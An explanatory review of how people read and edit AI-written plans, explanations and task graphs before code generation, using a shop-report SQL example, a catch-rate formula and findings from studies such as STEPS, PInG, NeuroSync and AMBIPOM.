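# Human review of editable plans before AI code generation

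## How plan review works and what it must do to catch an error

In plan review, a person reads, edits and approves an account of a program before an AI model writes the final code. The account can be a list of steps, a graph of tasks, an explanation, a set of tests or a longer document. These are all intermediate representations, a term for anything between a request and the final code that a person can read and edit. A plan is an intermediate representation that describes in ordinary language what the code will do, and in what steps. A specification is a longer statement of what the software must do, which a team keeps as a file to guide the model.

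Makers of coding tools offer plan review because ten lines of plan take less time to read than several hundred lines of code, a sentence is easier to change than a finished program, and people who cannot program can still read a plan. It is less clear whether reviewers also catch the model's mistakes, because reading the plan is only one of several things that have to go right.

### From a request to code

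These tools use large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text and code to predict the next token, a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The tool draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the sequence. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) gives the formal version of this loop.

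The probability of a whole program is then a product with one factor for each token. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) derives it from the chain rule of probability:

p(Y | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × p(y_L | y₁, …, y_(L−1), X)

Y is the program, and y₁ to y_L are its tokens. X is everything the model receives before generating Y, namely the request and any files or earlier conversation the tool sends with it.

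When a request leaves a question open, the model keeps generating tokens and fills the gap with whatever is probable given the rest of the request. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, gives the example of a developer who types "Add photo sharing to my app". The request doesn't specify the file format, the size limit, where photos are stored or who may delete them. The code will still implement some answer to each of these questions, and the code will look plausible whether or not the developer would have agreed with those answers.

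Once a person has approved a plan, the tool adds it to the text that the model receives, which is X in the formula. This makes code that fits the plan more probable, but not certain. The tool still draws each token from a distribution, so the same approved plan can lead to different programs on different runs.

In direct generation, the alternative to plan review, a model goes from the request to code without showing a person any intermediate representation. Lau and Guo (2025), in *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants*, surveyed 90 tools and found that most support this pattern. Direct generation can take many steps when the model works as a coding agent, which plans, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats this with little human input. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, which documents the company's own coding agent, describes the cycle as gathering context, taking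 action and verifying results, over dozens of actions if the task needs them. An agent that starts on the files as soon as it has the request is still doing direct generation, even if it plans as it works, because no person sees the plan. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, which covers a tool for data work, makes the same distinction. In Agent mode the agent begins implementing immediately, while Plan mode restricts it to read-only operations and produces a plan for the user to approve before any code is written.

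### Where a person can step in

Before writing code, the tool can ask the user clarifying questions or show a plan. A plan also exposes choices that the model has already made without asking, which clarifying questions would not bring out.

During coding, a person can approve the work piece by piece. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the tool stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user can also interrupt the agent at any point and redirect it. With this kind of approval, the person sees the real edits, but one at a time and without a view of the whole.

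Code review comes last, when a person examines the code the model has written. Many tools show the reviewer a "diff", which lists the lines that the edit adds and removes. The reviewer can now see the actual program and could in principle find every error in it, but doing so takes time and skill at reading code.

A user may approve a plan, then approve each edit, then read the finished diff. Strictly speaking, plan review is only the part that comes before the final code.

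### The basic cycle

The user makes a request, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits and approves it, and the agent writes the code. In Claude Code, the user switches to plan mode and types the request. The agent reads the project's files, runs commands to explore, and writes a plan. The tool blocks edits to the source until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass all permission checks. The user can approve the plan and let the agent work with few interruptions, approve it but check each edit, or send the agent back to keep planning with a note on what to change. A keyboard shortcut opens the plan in a text editor, where the user can rewrite it directly.

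Cursor's *Plan Mode* is the guide to a similar feature in a code editor built around AI. It lists nearly the same sequence, with clarifying questions at the start. Cursor recommends the feature for work that touches many files, for unclear requirements and for features that could be built in several ways. It considers direct generation fine for quick changes and familiar tasks. If a build comes out wrong, Cursor advises undoing the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again, which it says is often faster than fixing the code through further prompts.

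Working from a specification adds stages to the cycle. Piskala describes four, with a human review at each checkpoint: specify what the software should do, plan how to build it, implement it, and validate the result against the specification. Validation is needed because code can depart from a specification that everybody approved. Some tools have the model draft code first, then show the person an editable explanation of that draft. The person still reviews before the final code is generated, and the same questions apply.

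Approving a plan in Claude Code ends plan mode and lets the agent start editing. It does not guarantee what the edits will contain, even though Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, tells users to review the plan like a contract.

### A running example

Suppose the manager of an online shop in New York types: "Show me the average order value per customer last month." The shop keeps its orders in one database table and its registered customers' accounts in another. The model drafts this plan:

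1. Take every order placed last month, whatever its status: paid, pending or cancelled.
2. Group the orders by the buyer's email address.
3. For each buyer, add up the order values after discounts and divide by the number of orders.
4. Look up each buyer's name in the accounts table and list the names with their averages.

The plan is already useful because the request was ambiguous. "Average order value per customer" could mean one figure for each customer or one figure for the whole shop, and step 3 shows which reading the model took. The arithmetic in that step follows a standard definition. *Sales reports*, a help page from the e-commerce company Shopify, defines average order value as gross sales minus discounts, divided by the number of orders. This example assumes that the manager wants Shopify's definition throughout.

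Three things are nonetheless wrong.

The plan's first step wrongly counts cancelled orders, and a reviewer can see the error because the word "cancelled" appears in the plan. Shopify's gross sales include pending and unpaid orders but leave out cancelled ones. For a customer who placed orders of $40, $60 and $200 and cancelled the last, the plan gives an average of $100, but the manager wants $50.

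The plan also omits the time zone. "Last month" starts and ends at midnight, which comes at different moments in different places. If the database records times in UTC, the international reference time, an order that a New Yorker places at 9 p.m. on 31 October carries a timestamp of 1 a.m. on 1 November. Code that uses the stored times without converting them will leave that order out of October and wrongly include orders from the last evening of September. No sentence in the plan is false, so a reader can find the problem only by asking about something the plan leaves out.

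The last error exists only in the code. To carry out step 4, the program must join the two tables by matching rows in one with rows in the other. In SQL, the usual language for querying databases, a plain `JOIN` keeps only the rows that match, while a `LEFT JOIN` keeps every row of the first table and leaves blanks where there is no match. The model writes `JOIN`. Customers who bought as guests have no account to match, so the report omits them. Nothing in step 4 indicates this, so even a careful reader would approve it.

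All three are silent defects, errors that cause no test failure or other warning. The program runs, and the manager receives a tidy table of names and dollar amounts.

### The four conditions for a catch

For plan review to remove an error from the final program, four things must happen in order.

Reviewers can catch an error only if it shows in the plan. The error with the cancelled orders shows there, but the error in the join does not. The missing time zone is a borderline case because readers can notice the gap from the plan only if they already know that a database and a shop may use different time zones.

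To catch the error, the reviewer has to read step 1 and recognise that cancelled orders do not belong in the average. Automation bias and review fatigue both work against this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes earlier research that describes this as using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Review fatigue is the decline in care, or rise in strain, that comes with many or long reviews. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) records the phrase from programmers' own discussions.

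The edit then has to be right. If a manager spots the problem and changes step 1 to "paid orders only", the plan excludes pending orders as well as cancelled ones, and the average is still wrong by Shopify's definition. The correct edit excludes only cancelled orders.

Finally, the code has to follow the edit. For example, the edited plan may exclude cancelled orders, but the program may filter on the spelling "cancelled" when the database stores "canceled". The filter then matches nothing, and the program still includes cancelled orders. The match between an agent's work and the plan it received is called plan compliance.

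Research on human oversight of AI in other fields has arrived at similar requirements. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, hold that an overseer must have the relevant information, detect it, interpret it correctly, and then have a feasible way to intervene. Sterz and colleagues require that the person have real causal power over the system, which excludes "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. An editable plan is a pseudo-option to the extent that the generated code does not reflect the edits.

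Because each condition matters only once the earlier ones hold, the catch rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(catch) = P(shows) × P(noticed | shows) × P(edit right | shows, noticed) × P(code follows | shows, noticed, edit right)

The vertical bar means "given that". Take some invented figures. Suppose 80% of errors show in the plan, reviewers notice 40% of those, 90% of the resulting edits are right, and the code follows 90% of the right edits. Then

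0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.2592, or about 0.26.

In this invented example, 80 out of 100 errors are visible in the plan, the reviewer notices 32, about 29 get a correct edit, and about 26 are gone from the final code. The other 74 remain unless tests or code review catch them. The review fails to remove most of the errors even though three of the four steps have success rates of 80% or higher.

The catch rate cannot exceed its smallest factor. With a noticing rate of 0.4, it would reach only 0.4 even if every other factor were perfect. Doubling the noticing rate to 0.8 would double the catch rate from 0.26 to about 0.52, while perfect edits and perfect compliance together would raise it only to 0.32. For the join error, the first factor is zero, so even careful review of the plan cannot catch it.

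Each rate in the formula must come from the right group of errors, although the four events need not be independent. If researchers plant only visible errors in their plans, the share that people notice estimates the second factor. If they also plant hidden errors and report one overall share, that share already includes the first factor, and multiplying by it again would count the hidden errors twice. Rates also vary with the kind of error. A reviewer with an average rate of 0.4 might nearly always notice a wrong choice like the cancelled orders and almost never ask about a time zone.

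The product covers only plans that begin with an error. Reviewers can also make a harmful edit, which is a change that makes a correct plan wrong. The manager would make one by rewriting step 3 to divide by the number of customers. Errors introduced this way must be subtracted from the errors that the review removes.

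## Editable explanations made from draft code

Some tools have the model draft a program before the person reviews anything. The tool then translates the draft into ordinary language, the person edits the translation where it differs from what they wanted, and the tool regenerates the code to match.

Unlike a plan written before any code, an explanation of a draft describes code that already exists, so it can expose mistakes the model made while coding, such as the join that dropped guest buyers from the shop's report. How much it exposes depends on whether the tool translates the code by fixed rules or has a model write a summary.

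### Explaining a query clause by clause

The idea took shape in 2023 in two systems for people who work with data but may not know how to program. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents one of them, STEPS, which is for database queries. The user asks a question, and a model drafts a query in SQL. STEPS parses the query into a syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, and splits the tree into clauses, the parts of a query that begin with keywords such as `SELECT` or `WHERE`. Fixed rules then replace each keyword and operator with a phrase, so `SELECT` becomes "Return" and `ORDER BY` becomes "Sort the records based on". The phrases for each clause form a sentence, and STEPS lists the sentences in the order in which the database carries out the clauses. For example, a query begins with `SELECT`, but the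 sentence for that clause appears near the end of the list because the database carries it out late.

For the online shop, a draft query might look like this:

```sql
SELECT accounts.name, AVG(orders.net_value)
FROM orders JOIN accounts ON orders.email = accounts.email
WHERE orders.placed_at >= '2026-10-01'
  AND orders.placed_at < '2026-11-01'
GROUP BY accounts.email, accounts.name
```

Rules of this kind would turn it into roughly the following:

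1. Combine the orders with the accounts that have the same email address.
2. Keep the records where the order time is on or after 1 October 2026 and before 1 November 2026.
3. Group the records by email address and name.
4. Return the name and the average net order value.

The join now appears in the text, and a careful manager might ask what happens to orders that have no matching account. The cancelled orders, which the original plan mentioned explicitly, no longer appear. The query counts them because it has no filter to remove them, and a clause-by-clause translation describes only the clauses in the query. This version also omits the time zone.

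Suppose the manager thinks of the cancelled orders anyway and adds a step: "Keep the records where the status is not cancelled." STEPS turns edits back into SQL in two ways. For simple edits that replace a column, table or value, add a column to the output, or remove a column, it lines up the old and new sentences, finds what changed and makes the same change in the SQL clause. Anything more complex, including the manager's new step, goes to a neural model that writes one clause from one sentence. Tian and colleagues trained this model on 83,000 pairs of sentences and clauses, and in testing it produced the reference clause 90.6% of the time.

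STEPS then reassembles the query. It leaves unedited clauses alone, apart from a few repairs that keep the query valid. If there are now two `WHERE` clauses, it merges them, and if a clause refers to a table that the query doesn't yet use, it adds a join for that table. In Tian and colleagues' worked example, this is a plain `JOIN`, the same construct that dropped the shop's guest buyers. A user who asks only for one more column can therefore get a join they didn't request, and has to read the new query's explanation to find out.

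Tian and colleagues replaced the user with a script to test how well the mechanism works when the human makes no mistakes. The script compared each draft with the correct query, found every wrong clause and supplied an explanation of the right one. On Spider, a standard collection of database questions, the share of correct queries rose from 57.6% to 97.9%, so the edits repaired about 95% of the wrong drafts. Because the script found every error and always made the right edit, the 95% estimates only the last factor in the catch rate, which is how often the code follows a right edit. Even that estimate is probably too high, because the script worded its edits with the same explanation rules and paraphrasing tool that produced the training data, and real users word things differently.

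A study with 24 people compared STEPS with two earlier tools: MISP, which asks yes-or-no questions about columns, and DIY, which offers corrections in drop-down menus. Ten participants had never used SQL, ten knew the basics and four were fluent. Each participant had ten minutes with each tool to work on eight tasks. On average, they finished 6.7 tasks with STEPS and got 5.7 right, finished 5.4 with DIY and got 3.5 right, and finished 3.0 with MISP and got 1.7 right. People who had never used SQL did about as well as the others.

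About 14% of the queries that participants finished with STEPS were still wrong, even though the explanations they saw were accurate. Some of these errors came from ambiguous edits. When several tables had a column with the same name, users who hadn't looked closely at the database sometimes didn't specify which table they meant. STEPS beat two other correction tools in the study, but no group simply took the model's first answer, so the study doesn't measure how much STEPS improves on direct generation.

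*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system, from some of the same researchers, that connects the explanation to the data. Hovering over a column name in the explanation highlights that column in the database, and the user can open the intermediate result of each step. This would help the shop's manager with two of the three errors. If the intermediate table includes the order status, the manager could see the cancelled orders even though no sentence in the explanation mentions them. A manager who remembers a particular guest buyer could see that the buyer is missing after step 1. The intermediate results would not reveal the time zone error, because the rows would run from midnight on 1 October to just before midnight on 31 October, as the manager expects.

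### Explanations that double as requests

People often know what they want from a model but not how to word it to get the right code. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023), which describes the other early system, calls this the problem of abstraction matching, because the user has to find a wording at the level of detail that the model can act on. The system's solution, grounded abstraction matching, translates the model's code back into an editable request that should produce the same code again. The user sees what the model did and learns how to ask for it.

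The system is an add-in for Excel. It sends the user's request and table to Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, which writes a Python program. The add-in runs the program and puts the result in the spreadsheet. Fixed rules translate the program into a list of steps, and the user sees this list but never the Python.

In the worked example, a journalist has a table of astronauts with each person's total hours in space and a list of their missions, and asks for the average mission length. Codex generates code that counts the missions by counting how often "STS" occurs in the list. STS is the prefix for Space Shuttle flights, so the count omits all other missions. The journalist notices some empty cells in the new column, reads the steps and finds the mistake in the second one, which divides the hours by the count of "STS". She changes it to count the commas in the list and add one.

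The journalist looked more closely because of the empty cells, which belong to astronauts who never flew on the Shuttle. The same error in other rows leaves no gap. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space over one Shuttle mission and one Soyuz mission, so his correct average is 1,653.5 hours per mission, but the faulty code gives 3,307, which looks plausible. If every astronaut in the table had flown on the Shuttle at least once, the column would have had no gaps, and the journalist could have caught the error only by reading the second step closely or checking the figures herself.

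After an edit, the add-in joins all the steps into a new request, and Codex writes the whole program again. Any part of the program can therefore change, whereas STEPS keeps the clauses that the user didn't edit. To test how often the output changes even without an edit, Liu and colleagues fed unedited explanations back to Codex. The new program gave the same output about 85% of the time, both for 126 questions based on posts on a programming forum and for 191 requests from their own study.

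The study found little difference in performance. Twelve people used the add-in, and another twelve used a version without the translated steps, which instead prompted them to break the task down themselves and specify the kind of output they expected. All 24 completed all three tasks, so the tasks were too easy to show whether the steps help people catch errors. The group with translated steps took longer, averaging 32 minutes 38 seconds against 27 minutes 51 seconds, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Ratings of effort and usability were similar. Liu and colleagues instead report benefits in how well people understood what the model could do and how confident they felt.

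### Comments and summaries for general code

Both early systems translate code by rule, and the rules cover only small languages. STEPS handles the SQL keywords that occur in Spider, whose queries only read data. The Excel add-in handles parts of Python and of pandas, a Python library for working with tables. General software uses thousands of libraries, and a literal account of every operation would be long and hard to read. Most later tools therefore have a model write the explanation.

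*Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding* (Di and Zhang, 2025) describes PInG, a tool that uses a program's comments, which are notes for human readers, as editable explanations. PInG splits a Python draft into statements, and a small model called CodeBERT writes a comment for each. When a developer edits a comment, a second model keeps the code above it and regenerates the rest.

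Two annotators judged a sample of 385 comments and found 72% fully correct, 12% incomplete and 16% wrong. If the wrong comments were randomly distributed, a ten-statement program would have a more than 80% chance of containing at least one. A developer who sees a strange comment has to work out whether the code is wrong or only the comment. CodeBERT dates from 2020, and newer models write better comments.

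Di and Zhang also tested what skilled editing can achieve. Two experienced programmers took programs that had failed their tests, used the comments to find the faulty statements, and rewrote those comments. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, one round of edits raised the success rate of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 46.3% to 63.4% and the stronger DeepSeek Coder's from 74.4% to 79.9%. Across the four models tested, the edits repaired between 16% and 32% of the failing programs, far below the 95% for STEPS. The programmers already knew that each program was wrong, so the gap can't be explained by their failing to suspect a problem. The results don't show whether the right edit was hard to express as a comment on one statement or the second model didn't carry it out.

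Twelve people, ten of them professional developers, then used PInG and two other tools on different tasks, with 20 minutes per task. Ten solved their task with PInG, eight with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that suggests completions, and three with a tool that builds a program from successive instructions but doesn't let the user revise earlier code. Average times were 14.65, 16.37 and 19 minutes, respectively. PInG's lead over Copilot was two people, which is only weak evidence that the comments helped.

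*Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification* (Tang, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 15 developers who were changing existing code. They could type an instruction, or ask OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarize a block of code in one to three sentences and then edit the summary to describe the code they wanted. They succeeded on 93.0% of the subtasks where they used only summaries, 84.2% where they used only instructions, and 80.0% where they used both.

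The developers chose the method themselves, so these figures don't show that summaries work better. They tended to edit summaries for small changes and type instructions for broad ones, and some may have mixed the two because their first attempt failed. The ratings are easier to interpret. Developers found summaries more helpful for understanding the code (a median of 6 against 4) and instructions easier for specifying a change (6 against 5). One participant complained that the summary came out differently each time, which makes it hard to tell whether the code has changed or only the wording.

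NaturalEdit (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) summarizes code at three levels of detail, as prose or bullet points, and highlights the matching code when the user hovers over a phrase. The user types an instruction, the model proposes a change to the summary, and the user corrects or approves that change before the model edits the code.

Twelve developers used both NaturalEdit and a simpler version with a fixed summary, which they had to edit by hand, and a box for direct instructions. They completed 86.1% of subtasks correctly with NaturalEdit and 88.9% with the simpler version, a difference of one subtask in 36. They took an average of 20.67 and 19.92 minutes, respectively. In the simpler version, developers mostly ignored the summary and made 55 of their 63 changes by direct instruction, so the study comes close to comparing review of a summary with no review. Reviewing the summary made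 no measurable difference to correctness, but it made developers more satisfied with the changes (a median rating of 7 against 5) and gave them a stronger sense of control (6 against 5).

Tang and colleagues also ran the process without a person, on two benchmarks of code changes. The model, GPT-4.1, updated the summary according to the instruction and then wrote code from the updated summary. Its success rate was on average 1.92% lower than when it followed the instruction directly. With short, vague instructions, the summary made almost no difference (+0.48%). With detailed ones, it lowered the success rate by 4.45%, probably because a summary leaves out some of the details. The summary therefore doesn't improve the code by itself, and any gain has to come from what a person notices and changes.

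### Verifiable literate programming

By 2026, researchers were also applying rules to general code. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates Python into structured English. Literate programming is Donald Knuth's 1984 proposal that programmers should write programs for people to read as well as for machines to run.

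Before building it, they checked how many errors such a translation could show. They gave 148 difficult Python tasks to DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, collected the bugs and translated each program. Two experienced programmers judged that a reader could recognise 156 of DeepSeek's 191 bugs (82%) and 169 of Claude's 203 (83%) from the translation alone. For most of these, the faulty line and a few lines around it were enough.

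This is the closest available estimate of the first factor in the catch rate, the share of errors that show. It is an upper estimate because the programmers had the test results and error messages and knew what they were looking for. Most of the bugs that didn't show involved how Python libraries behave: which function the model picked, what an argument means, or what a function returns. The largest group of bugs that did show (44% to 47%) came from requests that left something open, where the model made a plausible choice the user hadn't asked for. Counting cancelled orders is an error of this kind.

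The translation is mostly deterministic. Fixed rules convert conditions, loops, calculations and assignments, so the same code always gives the same text for these parts. Calls to library functions are harder, because there are too many functions for fixed rules and their names often mean little to a layperson. For these calls, a model writes a short verb phrase such as "compute a distance matrix", and the rules still supply the inputs, the destination of the result and the surrounding logic. A mistake by the model can therefore misname an action but can't hide a loop or a condition.

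Because a full translation is nearly as long as the program, the system is designed so that people don't have to read all of it. A model compares the user's request with the translation piece by piece, highlights passages that may not match, and writes a question about each. The user answers, the model repairs the code, and the system translates it again. After the user approves the text, automated checks follow, including some based on formal conditions.

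The largest reported gains come from simulated users. Across two models and two benchmarks, the share of correct programs rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%. The simulated user was a language model that had access to the correct solution but could respond only to the passages and questions the system showed it. Eight real people also tried the system on tasks where the first draft had failed. Each did two tasks with it and six with three rival methods, including PInG. The real users' success rate with the system was between the simulated rates for the two models, which is encouraging but is based on 16 attempts.

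The questions carry a risk, because a user who reads only the highlighted passages depends on a model to find the errors, and the model may miss an error for the same reason that the error appeared in the draft. With GPT-5.4 as the model, between 55% and 66% of the questions led to a change in the code, but Yuan and colleagues don't separately report how many errors went unflagged. Long programs also produced many questions, about 86 per task on a benchmark of financial code, compared with about 9 on general programming tasks.

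### Faithful explanations and model-written ones

Every part of a rule-based explanation corresponds to something in the code. If the query contains a join, the explanation includes it. A model-written summary doesn't guarantee this. It can describe a filter that the code lacks, leading the reviewer to approve behavior the code doesn't have, or it can omit the most important operation.

Plainly wrong descriptions seem to be less of a problem than they were with CodeBERT. When two experts rated NaturalEdit's summaries and their links to the code on six programming tasks, most average scores were between 4.5 and 5 out of 5. The lowest, 3.75, was for how well the most detailed prose version made important changes stand out, since they were hard to find among so many small insertions and deletions. Rule-based text usually has this problem, and a model-written summary evidently does too once it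 is detailed enough to be complete. Shorter summaries avoid the problem by leaving out some of the details.

A one-sentence summary of the shop's program might read, "Calculates each customer's average order value for last month." This is a fair summary, but it doesn't reveal any of the three errors. It is also easy to approve because it is nearly identical to the manager's request. A more detailed summary might mention that the program includes orders of every status, but whether that detail appears depends on the model.

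Rules produce a clear explanation of the join only if their author wrote them with the reader in mind. "Combine the orders with the accounts that have the same email address" is accurate, but a manager who has never used a database may not realise that this removes the other orders. "Keep only orders whose buyer has an account" describes the same operation and makes the consequence plain. The manager would then have to make an edit that the tool can carry out. The right fix is a `LEFT JOIN`, which STEPS could write only if that keyword occurs in Spider.

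In Python the join is harder to see. A program that uses pandas would probably call `merge`, which drops unmatched rows by default. Because this behaviour is a default, it appears nowhere in the draft, and a faithful translation of the code won't include it. Readers in the bug study mostly couldn't recognise this sort of library detail. Yuan and colleagues partly make up for this by having a model consult the function's documentation and ask the user when several behaviours are plausible. Here it could ask "Should buyers without an account appear in the report?", which any shop manager can answer.

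Questions like this also offer the best chance of catching the other two errors, which are omissions from the code. Rules can translate only what the code contains, so the manager has to think of cancelled orders and time zones unaided unless a model's questions cover them. Those questions might well cover cancelled orders if the model has information about how shops usually calculate sales. They are less likely to cover the time zone, since no time zone appears in the request or the code and the dates in the query look correct.

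## Plans and task breakdowns written before any code

A plan written before any code describes how the model has interpreted the request, so it can state decisions that a translation of finished code leaves out, such as "count orders of every status" or "treat order times as New York time". But there is no program yet to check the plan against, and the model may write code that differs from it.

Like commercial plan modes, most of these tools add the revised plan to the model's input. The tools differ in what the plan contains and what else changes when someone edits it.

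### Assumptions and steps for data analysis

People who analyse data with a chatbot often discover its assumptions only by reading its code. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues watched 15 people use ChatGPT with a plug-in that ran its code. Of the participants' 301 prompts, 36 corrected an assumption the model had made. The researchers then built two tools that let users view and edit the model's assumptions.

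Phasewise handles the whole task at once. It lists the data columns that the model selects as relevant, with editable assumptions under each, such as the units or format of the values. Users can also open summary statistics for any column. The model then uses the assumptions to write a list of steps, which users can also edit before it writes the code.

Stepwise handles one subgoal at a time, such as cleaning a column. The model proposes assumptions and actions for the subgoal, and the user edits them. The tool then generates and runs the code before the model moves on to the next subgoal. Users therefore see some of the code before the rest of the plan, so Stepwise mixes plan review with code review.

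In both tools, an edit affects only what comes after it. To generate the code, the tool sends the model everything before it, from the original request to the edited assumptions. If a user corrects the code and then changes an earlier assumption, the tool regenerates the code without the correction, though the old version stays in a separate tab. Edits to the code never change the assumptions above it, so the plan on the screen can stop matching the program. The model also sometimes failed to apply an edited assumption. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that a model's output can easily fail to reflect a small change in a long, complicated prompt.

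Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python tried both tools and a chat baseline, all running GPT-4 Turbo. They did two tasks with each system and had 15 minutes per task. Every task contained two traps, and the model alone had failed each task in all ten runs on every system. In one task, participants had to find the five highest-rated products by Nivea, a cosmetics brand. The data listed the brand under several sub-brands, and the ratings needed cleaning. When participants thought they had finished, an experimenter checked the result and gave a hint if an error remained.

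The planning tools made no measurable difference to performance. Participants failed to complete one of 36 tasks with the baseline, two of 36 with Phasewise and four of 36 with Stepwise, too few failures for a statistical comparison. Tasks took an average of about 9.1 minutes with the baseline, 11.0 with Phasewise and 9.8 with Stepwise, and these differences could be due to chance. In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants declared the task finished while an error remained, even though the researchers had told them that finding the model's mistakes was their job. They needed 13 hints with the baseline, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.61).

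People reported more control with both planning tools than with the baseline and said it was easier to check the solution and fix mistakes, although they did not feel more successful. These ratings can't be credited to the plans alone, because the planning tools also let people edit the code and run side queries on the data, and the baseline allowed neither.

The baseline showed the model's assumptions as a fixed list above the code. The study therefore compares editable assumptions with read-only ones and doesn't test the effect of having a plan versus having none. One participant reported accepting the fixed list without question but examining editable assumptions more critically.

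### An editable task graph

*NeuroSync* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the plan as a graph. Each node is a subtask in ordinary language, and arrows show which subtasks depend on which. A tree next to the graph lists the user's goals and links each goal to the subtasks that serve it.

In the worked example, a journalism student with no programming experience asks for a script to collect media articles. The graph includes a content safety check that she doesn't want and has no step for the headings within an article. She deletes the check, adds a node for the headings and connects it to the others. She can't work out how to draw another change, so she types an instruction and a model revises the graph. Once she confirms the result, the tool turns the graph into text and sends it to the code-writing model with her request.

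The graph that Zhang and colleagues call the model's "understanding" comes from a separate, much smaller model. They trained the small model on examples in which a large model had first written code and then extracted the tasks from that code. The small model learned to predict those tasks directly from the request, which saves time but means that the graph, before anyone edits it, is one model's prediction of what another will write. On 40 test requests, its best version scored 0.93 out of 1 for words shared with the slower method's output, up from 0.86 before training. Word overlap is a lenient test, since "remove cancelled orders" and "keep cancelled orders" share two of their three words.

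Twelve postgraduates with little coding experience, from fields such as design, linguistics and economics, did one task with NeuroSync and one with a chat interface that had no graph. One task was to collect the content of a web article, and the other was to transcribe a recording and extract keywords. Participants took an average of 13.9 minutes with NeuroSync and 23.8 with the chat interface, and made an average of 1.3 requests to the model compared with 3.9 (p < 0.001 for both). Workload, measured by a standard questionnaire, was about a third lower with NeuroSync. Participants rated NeuroSync 6.67 out of 7 for avoiding code that departed from their intentions, compared with 4.08 for the chat interface.

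The study did not score code correctness separately. A facilitator told participants whether their result was complete or needed more work, so errors show up as extra time and requests. The fall in requests is still indirect evidence of better first drafts, since most people apparently needed only one request.

These results look much better than those for Phasewise and Stepwise, and the design of the studies may explain why. Zhang and colleagues gave participants part of each task in writing and the rest aloud so that they couldn't paste in all the requirements. This made incomplete requests likely, and a graph is good at showing what is missing. Kazemitabaar and colleagues put their traps mostly in the data, and their participants were experienced programmers who could find errors by reading the code, while most of the postgraduates could not. The NeuroSync study had no version with a read-only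 graph, so it didn't measure how much of the benefit came from editing.

### A running statement of what the system has understood

Plans can also grow during a conversation. *PwR* (YM, Ganesan and colleagues, 2023) describes Programming with Representations, a tool for building chatbots. The user describes the chatbot in a series of messages. After each one, GPT-4 updates three lists: the chatbot's knowledge, its rules, and its variables, such as the score in a quiz. The user can edit the lists directly or send another message.

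The finished chatbot works directly from these lists, so edits don't have to be translated into code. But the model still interprets the rules each time it runs, so its output can vary. One participant's quiz sometimes labelled its four options with numbers and sometimes with letters.

GPT-4 also adjusts the lists to remove contradictions, which can have unexpected effects. After an edit, one participant had two rules that awarded different numbers of coins for an answer, and the system deleted both.

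The statement made misinterpretations easy to spot. One participant wanted a quiz to award 100 points for the first question, 200 for the next "and so on". The rule on the screen awarded 200 points for every question after the first. The participant suspected a misunderstanding, read the rule and rewrote it. Testing would have revealed the error at the third question, but reading the rule was quicker.

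Fourteen people from the researchers' own organisation built 33 chatbots in the study, and twelve of them said the statement helped them understand what the system was doing. The study had no baseline and did not measure whether the chatbots were correct, so its only evidence of benefit is participants' reports of understanding and control.

Expert programmers in the study read the statement to verify the system's interpretation. Intermediate programmers mostly glanced at it to see that something had changed, and novices largely ignored it. Words such as "variable" put one novice off, even though the statement was in English. Participants sent 214 messages but made only 42 direct edits, partly because they feared breaking something.

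People also used the statement to diagnose problems after they appeared. One intermediate programmer sent 15 messages before testing her quiz, which then failed to move on to the next question. She read the rules carefully only then, and found that she had never asked it to do so.

### Easier editing and better plans

If editing is laborious or risky, better editing tools might lead to better plans. He, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with AMBIPOM in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*. The tasks were questions, such as what the average tuition is at five top universities, rather than programming projects. AMBIPOM represents a plan as a graph and assigns its nodes to separate agents for search, mathematics, code and common sense.

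Thirteen people from an industry research lab repaired plans that could contain errors. In the simpler version of the tool, they could edit nodes by hand or ask the model to revise the whole plan. The full version added feedback on a selected part of the plan and commands to merge or split nodes. Each participant did four tasks with each version.

Participants reached the right answer in 71.2% of tasks with the simpler version (37 of 52) and 63.5% with the full one (33 of 52). Average times were almost identical, at a little over eight minutes. Participants found direct editing less demanding with the full version (3.9 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale), but effort was the only one of these measures that improved. The sample is too small to show that the extra commands did harm. Later in the session, participants checked intermediate results less carefully and began to accept answers that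 merely looked plausible.

The final plans scored 2.8 to 2.9 out of 3 for containing the essential steps, yet about a third of the answers were wrong. The score measures whether a step is present, not whether the agent carries it out properly or whether a search returns the right figure.

He and colleagues also measured how well a model carries out feedback on a plan. They took correct plans, broke them in known ways and gave the model exact repair instructions. On arithmetic problems, revising the whole plan led to the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 55% when the model saw and revised only the selected part. For repairs that added a missing step, the figures were 86% and 13%. A revision that looks right on its own may not supply what the other steps need.

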